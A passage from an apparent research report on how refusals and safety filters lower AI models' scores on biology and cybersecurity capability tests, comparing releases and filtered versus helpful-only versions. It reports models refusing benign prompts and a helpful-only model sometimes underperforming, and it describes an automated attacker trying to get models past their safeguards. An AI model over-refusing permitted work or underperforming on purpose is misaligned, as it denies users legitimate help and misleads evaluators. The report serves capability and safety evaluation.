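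Refusals don't explain all of the difference in scores. Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on Fragment Design, and Opus 4 could have reached at most 0.86 even with full marks on every attempt it refused. An evaluator who ignored refusals would rank the two models correctly but could overstate the gap, which was 0.62 as scored and could have been as small as 0.10 without refusals.

### Changes from one release to the next

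BioTIER is the best single test for tracking changes across a company's releases, because Marshall and colleagues ran old and new models on the same prompts between April and July 2026. They retested one model from each of four companies on 2 July. The table shows the share of hazardous prompts that the models refused.

| Company | Older models | Newer models | Second run of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
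| Anthropic | Opus 4: just over 90% | Opus 4.6: 94.1%; Opus 4.7: 95.5%; Opus 4.8: 94.9% | Opus 4.8: 95.0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 models: about 9% to 12% | Gemini 3 Flash: 54.3%; Gemini 3.1 Pro: 45.5% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 73.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 models: about 11% to 26% | GPT-5: 73.4%; GPT-5.4: 73.3%; GPT-5.5: 67.2% | GPT-5.5: 52.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning: 77.3% | Grok 4.20: 80.2% | Grok 4.20: 68.0% |

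Refusal rates rose by more than 30 percentage points between generations of Google's models, and by nearly 50 between OpenAI's GPT-4 models and the full-size GPT-5. Smaller versions of GPT-5 refused less often than the full-size model, at 46.9% for GPT-5 mini and 59.6% for GPT-5 nano.

Smaller changes between releases are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's refusal rate was 6 points lower than GPT-5.4's in its first run, and it fell another 15 points in its second run, under the same model name. Much of the apparent difference between two releases could therefore come from the date of the test.

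Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate changed the most, rising from 45.5% to 73.5% as Google's own filter came to account for almost all of its refusals. The share of harmless prompts it answered changed by no more than about 2 points. RefusalBench found in May that the model refused only 17.0% of dual-use prompts, but that figure may no longer describe what a customer would get.

Anthropic's models already refused so many hazardous prompts that their refusal rates had little room to rise, so the changes between models appear mainly on harmless prompts. RefusalBench found 23 prompts that Opus 4.7 mostly refused and Opus 4.6 didn't, 21 of them benign, and found no prompts where the reverse was true. BioTIER suggests that Anthropic then reduced refusals of harmless prompts, since Opus 4.8 refused at most 13.7% of them, against 21.3% for Opus 4.7. However, Fable 5 refused medical questions far more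 often than Opus 4.8 did.

LatchBio tested xAI's Grok 4.6 on BioSecBench-Refusal and reports that nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself, while most other models' refusals came from filters. Refusals like Grok's are harder for an evaluator to remove, because switching off a filter won't recover the missing answers. Grok 4.6 was also the only model to refuse more than half of the concealed hazards and answer more than half of the routine tasks in every agent program. LatchBio found that the version being served at the time did much better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6, but it gives few figures.

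### Developer, release or access path?

The company that made a model only weakly predicts how often it refuses. On BioTIER's hazardous prompts, refusal rates range from 28.1% to 96.4% for Anthropic's models and from about 11% to at least 76% for OpenAI's. The three Mistral models are unusually consistent, with rates between 9.1% and 10.2%.

The kind of question a model refuses seems to depend on its developer. Anthropic's models tend to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones, and three of them had almost the same refusal rates at every level of RefusalBench. This pattern may come from shared filters rather than training.

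The large jumps between generations of Google and OpenAI models are bigger than any change Marshall and colleagues saw in a single model over time, so they are due to the releases. The gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 is also due to the release, specifically the protections Anthropic chose for each model. The 6-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is too small to attribute to either the release or the test date.

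The access path had its clearest effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused more often once Google's filter took over. It probably also explains at least a large part of Anthropic's odds ratio of 21. Testing this would require running the RefusalBench prompts on the same Claude models with the filters switched off. Open-weight models come closest to allowing such a test, since anyone can run them without a provider's filter. On World Class Biology, they refused so rarely that their raw scores need almost no correction.

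## What does the same model score when its refusals are removed?

The most direct way to measure score deflation is to give the same test to two versions of a model, one that refuses and one that doesn't. The second version answers the questions the first refuses, so this comparison includes them, whereas refusal-corrected accuracy leaves them out.

Suppose again that a released model answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 60 right. A helpful-only version answers all 100 and gets 73 right: 64 of the 80 that both versions answered and 9 of the 20 that the released model refused. Refusals therefore account for only 9 of the 13 points between the two scores. The other 4 come from questions that both versions answered, so they must have another cause, such as different training or chance.

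Let a′ be the helpful-only version's accuracy on the questions the released model answered, and q′ its accuracy on those the released model refused. Then:

difference in scores = (1 − r) × (a′ − a) + r × q′

Only r × q′ estimates the score deflation. An evaluator needs the results for each question to separate it from the rest, because the two total scores give only the sum.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5

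The cleanest comparison is between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The two models have the same weights, according to Anthropic's release report, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), so differences in training can't explain a gap between their scores.

Fable 5's filters triggered consistently on every cybersecurity test Anthropic tried. When they trigger in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and publishes no separate cyber scores for Fable 5. The table therefore uses Opus 4.8's scores as a stand-in for Fable 5 with fallback. All four tests are agentic, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

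| Test | Task | Mythos 5, filters off | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 points |
| OSS-Fuzz | make open-source software crash, with no clues about the flaw | 80.0% | 61.5% | 18.5 points |
| ExploitBench | exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 67% | 35% | 32 points |
| Firefox 147 | turn known crashes into a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 points |

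(The ExploitBench figures are the average share of 16 milestones reached, from 10.75 for Mythos 5 and 5.56 for Opus 4.8.)

Refusals lower scores by 6 to 80 points, even though the filters trigger consistently on all the tests. When a fallback model answers, the loss is r × (q − c), where c is the fallback model's score. Opus 4.8 nearly matches Mythos 5 at reproducing a flaw from a description, but it rarely produces a working Firefox exploit.

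Programmers who use Anthropic's API directly get no fallback by default. Without one, Fable 5 could lose up to 84 points on CyberGym instead of 6, though any work it finished before the block would reduce that loss.

On ExploitBench, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Mythos 5 also made 410 runs (41 flaws, five attempts at each, in two set-ups), so Anthropic seems to have applied the filters to the Mythos 5 transcripts without stopping the runs. If so, Anthropic could work out Fable 5's score without fallback by counting the milestones Mythos 5 reached before each flag, but it doesn't report that score.

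The table may understate what a customer loses with fallback, because Anthropic measured Opus 4.8's ExploitBench score with all safeguards off, and the public version has its own cyber filters. In *MobileCybench*, blocks from such filters affected a quarter of Opus 4.8's runs, even on a verified account.

Anthropic also measured the effect of safeguards without removing them. It wrote short hacking tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to a refusal or block rather than a lack of skill. An automated attacker then tried to get each model to do the tasks, and succeeded on 73% of them with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. If Fable 5 without filters would have done at least as well as Opus 4.7, its safeguards prevented at least 68% of the tasks. Fable 5 would probably score even lower on an ordinary benchmark, because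 nobody would be trying to get past the filters.

The gap between such pairs can change with each release. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1's filters to block the same risky exchanges as before but allow vulnerability discovery. Fable 5.1 might therefore lose fewer points than Fable 5 on tests of finding vulnerabilities and about as many on tests of exploiting them.

### Biology scores from helpful-only versions

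For its automated tests on known biological weapons, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5. It used the final Mythos 5 for its RNA-design and virus-shell tests, which weren't prone to refusals. Choosing the version to suit the test is a sensible way to measure ability, but it means none of these biology tests has a score for both versions. Anthropic didn't compare the two versions directly, though it expects their risk-relevant abilities to be broadly similar.

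An earlier, helpful-only version of Fable 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 47% for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. If the filters caught every question in the virology test and Opus 4.8 answered instead, Fable 5 would have scored about 47%, a loss of 9 points. Without a fallback model, it would have scored zero, a loss of 56 points. These estimates are rough because they assume the final model is as capable as the earlier helpful-only version.

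SecureBio's results for both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on the Screening Evasion task provide a more direct comparison. Refusals seem to have reduced the model's score on that task to zero.

Even when r is high, refusals lower the score very little if q is low. In an example from outside biology, the fully trained Claude Opus 5 refused tasks that tested whether it could run an online influence campaign by itself. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version, which did not have those refusals, was still well below the ability needed to run such a campaign.

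### GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on life-science data. The company also trained the model not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, although it still refuses malicious requests that would help someone make a biological weapon (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Only approved organisations can use the model, and no filter blocks its replies in real time.

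On Labwork Bench, which tests whether a model can link changes in a laboratory procedure to their results, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 55.8%. For refusals to explain the whole 7.4-point gap, GPT-5.5 would have to have refused at least 7.4% of the questions, and that minimum assumes it would have got all of them right. If it would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, it would have to have refused about 12%, since 55.8 is about 88% of 63.2.

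Refusal rates that high seem unlikely. SecureBio found that, with the filters off, GPT-5.5 refused 0% to 4.9% of questions on four written biology tests. The extra training in biology probably explains most of the gap.

OpenAI also ran six tests of biological and chemical risk, and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on five. The exception was a multiple-response virology test with questions from SecureBio. GPT-5.5 had refused nothing on SecureBio's own virology test, so it probably refused few questions on this one. Since OpenAI also hadn't specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, it isn't surprising that the score didn't rise.

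For this pair of models, a control test on another subject can't separate the two explanations. Normally, if the less cautious model does better only in the subject where its refusals changed, refusals are a likely cause. OpenAI reports that these models are about equally capable outside biology, but the extra training and the change in refusals both concerned biology, so either could explain a gain limited to that subject.

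### Four pairs of security agents

Outside researchers can attempt a similar comparison with open-weight models, because other people publish modified versions that refuse less. In May 2026, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* compared four models with their modified versions: Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4.

Each version attempted 30 security tasks five times, for 150 runs. The tasks used small pieces of code with planted flaws. Working in an isolated environment, the models had to locate a flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, prove that it could be triggered, confirm that a repair worked, or write a report. Each version also made 100 runs at ordinary coding tasks with the same tools. The coding figures below combine two published sets.

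| Model | Security, original | Security, modified | Ordinary coding, original | Ordinary coding, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 39 of 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 | 0 of 100 | 41 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 | 3 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

The larger Gemma model's success rate rose from 0.7% to 14.0%, even though neither version of either Gemma model refused anything in the security runs. Since r is 0, r × q′ is also 0, so the entire difference must come from a′ − a.

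Results on ordinary coding tasks support this conclusion. The modified Gemma models led the originals by about 40 points on these tasks, a much larger gap than on the security tasks, even though the coding work gave no reason to refuse. The larger original model also did no better when told that the security work was local, defensive and authorised. It succeeded in none of 150 runs with that statement, compared with one run without it.

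The original Gemma models' score of 0 out of 200 on ordinary coding looks suspicious, since models of this size should manage at least a few simple repairs. Part of the problem was the program that connected the models to their tools. With a strict version, the larger original model failed all 50 runs on a ten-task subset, mostly because it listed the same files repeatedly or sent badly formed commands. A more forgiving version eliminated those errors, but the model still solved none of the 50. It sometimes read the right file and then named the wrong function. The modified model solved 5 with the strict program and 10 with the forgiving one. The test may have suited the modified models better.

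In the other two pairs, the modified model succeeded less often than the original. Qwen's drop from 8 successes to 3 could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The modified Llama model used the tools incorrectly in 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the original, so the modification appears to have damaged its ability to follow the test's instructions.

All the Gemma versions also scored zero on tasks that required proving a flaw could be triggered and on tasks that required confirming a repair. The proof tasks are the closest to an attack, and a cautious model would be most likely to refuse them. Even if it refused them all, it would have scored no lower on them than these versions did.

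The researchers call such pairs "not clean causal counterfactuals", because a modified version can differ from the original in more than its refusals. Before starting, they set four conditions for blaming safety training for a gap:

- The modified version succeeds more often.
- The original refuses or holds back more.
- The original fails at steps that are specific to security work.
- Ordinary coding tasks don't show a similar gap.

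The Gemma pairs clearly fail the last condition, and because neither version refused any questions, there is little support for the second. The study is therefore good evidence that scores can differ widely between versions for reasons other than refusals, but it provides almost no evidence about how many points models lose by refusing.

### Other differences between versions

A helpful-only version may still perform below its ability. Anthropic found that its helpful-only Mythos 5 considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks, but doesn't think this significantly affected its conclusions. Any effect would make both q′ and the estimated deflation too low.

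A released model may also give weaker answers without refusing, and the lost marks would appear in a′ − a. Weaker answers can also have causes other than caution. On a long virology task, the helpful-only Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the older Opus 4.7's 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's replies were typically shorter and often skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewarded.

The models being compared can also differ in how much computing they are given. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 Pro about ten times as much as GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and expected it to do better on some tests for that reason. A fair comparison gives both models the same computing budget, tools and prompts.

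Developers sometimes report test results for a different version of a model from the one they release. The blogger thezvi argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI did this in its report on o1. If he is right, comparing the reported scores with the released model's would mix the effect of refusals with that of later training. He also thought that o1's scores on many of the risk tests were too low to take seriously.

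### Why developers test without refusals, and what outsiders can do

Developers mainly want to know what would happen if the safeguards failed. Anthropic considers the underlying model's ability most relevant to its cyber risk assessment, and some trusted partners can already use Mythos 5 without the cyber filters. It also thinks a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. The public version's score would be a poor guide to what the model could do in either case.

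Anthropic gives some outside evaluators similar access, to versions with safety training, without it, or both. Evaluators with only the public version may see too few of the model's own decisions to study them. LatchBio calls its results on GPT-5.5's judgement of biology tasks preliminary for this reason.

Outsiders can compare a model before and after its provider loosens the filters, as Kassianik and colleagues did on Cybench after OpenAI verified their account. Providers also change their filters without notice, so an evaluator should do both runs as close together in time as possible.

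### Do the direct comparisons agree with the corrected scores?

The Cybench runs allow the best check. The three GPT-5.6 models' scores fell even on the defensive test, where refusals can't have been the reason, so the last column adds those lost points back. Without that adjustment, the refusal-corrected scores from before verification look about 13 or 14 points too high for all three models.

| Model | Refusal-corrected, before verification | Raw accuracy, after verification | Points lost on the defensive test | Raw accuracy after verification, plus those points |
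|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 87.2% | 12.6 | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.7% | 85.5% | 14.2 | 99.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86.9% | 72.6% | 12.5 | 85.1% |

With this adjustment, the two methods agree to within 2 points for every model. This gives some support to the corrected scores, including Sol's, which came from only 11 attempts. But the adjustment is crude because it assumes that whatever lowered the defensive scores lowered the Cybench scores by the same amount, which nobody has tested. Some of the agreement must also be luck, since sampling error alone is about 6 points for a score like Sol's 87.2%.

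Fable 5's filters left only 3 of 410 ExploitBench runs unflagged, too few to estimate a score by correcting for the flagged runs. Mythos 5's result was the only way to find out how capable the model was.

The original Gemma 4 31B refused nothing, so its corrected score is the same as its raw score, 0.7%, while the modified version scored 14.0%. The corrected score is the better estimate here because the two versions also differed by 39 points on ordinary coding.

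A helpful-only score would be especially useful for Claude Opus 4 on SecureBio's Molecular Biology test. The model refused so many questions that its score on the full test could lie anywhere in a range more than 50 points wide. Testing a helpful-only version would narrow that range, as long as it scored about the same as the released model on the questions both answered.
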